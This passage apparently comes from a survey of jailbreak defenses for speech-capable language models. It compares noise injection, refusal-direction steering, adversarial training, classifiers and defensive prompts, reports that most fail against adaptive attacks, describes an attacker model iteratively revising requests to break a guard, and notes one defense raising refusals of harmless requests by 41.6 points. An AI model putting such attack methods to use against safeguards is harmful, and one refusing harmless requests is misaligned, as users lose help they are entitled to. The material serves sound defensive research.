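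Lin et al. tried to avoid this problem by adding a direction associated with refusal to the model's activations, after removing the part it shares with harmless questions. When Liao et al. retested this method, it lowered the unsafe rate on all three collections but raised refusals of harmless requests by 41.6 points. Peri et al. and Djanibekov et al. tested noise on general questions, so their results don't show how noise affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

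### The defenses side by side

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 defenses for language models and found that none was robust to strong adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks don't always need gradients. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a second language model writes a request, reads the reply and revises the request. A similar attacker could probe a guard through an ordinary voice interface.

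| Defense | Retraining | Extra model runs | Attacks addressed | Adaptive attacker tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | None | None | Optimized perturbations | Yes; most attacks succeeded |
| ALMGuard | Trains a perturbation, not the model | None | Optimized perturbations, some wording attacks | Yes, on one model; most attacks succeeded |
| Activation patching | None | About two, plus a denoiser | Optimized perturbations | No |
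| Adversarial training | Yes | None | Optimized perturbations | Yes; about 29% got an unsafe answer on the larger model |
| AEGIS | Small added parts only | Unclear for flagged requests | Wording attacks, varied speech, dialogues | No |
| VoiceShield | Separate classifier | One short classifier run | Mainly explicit harmful wording | No |
| Defensive prompt | None | None | Wording attacks, varied speech, audio edits | Similar prompts on one model; most attacks succeeded |
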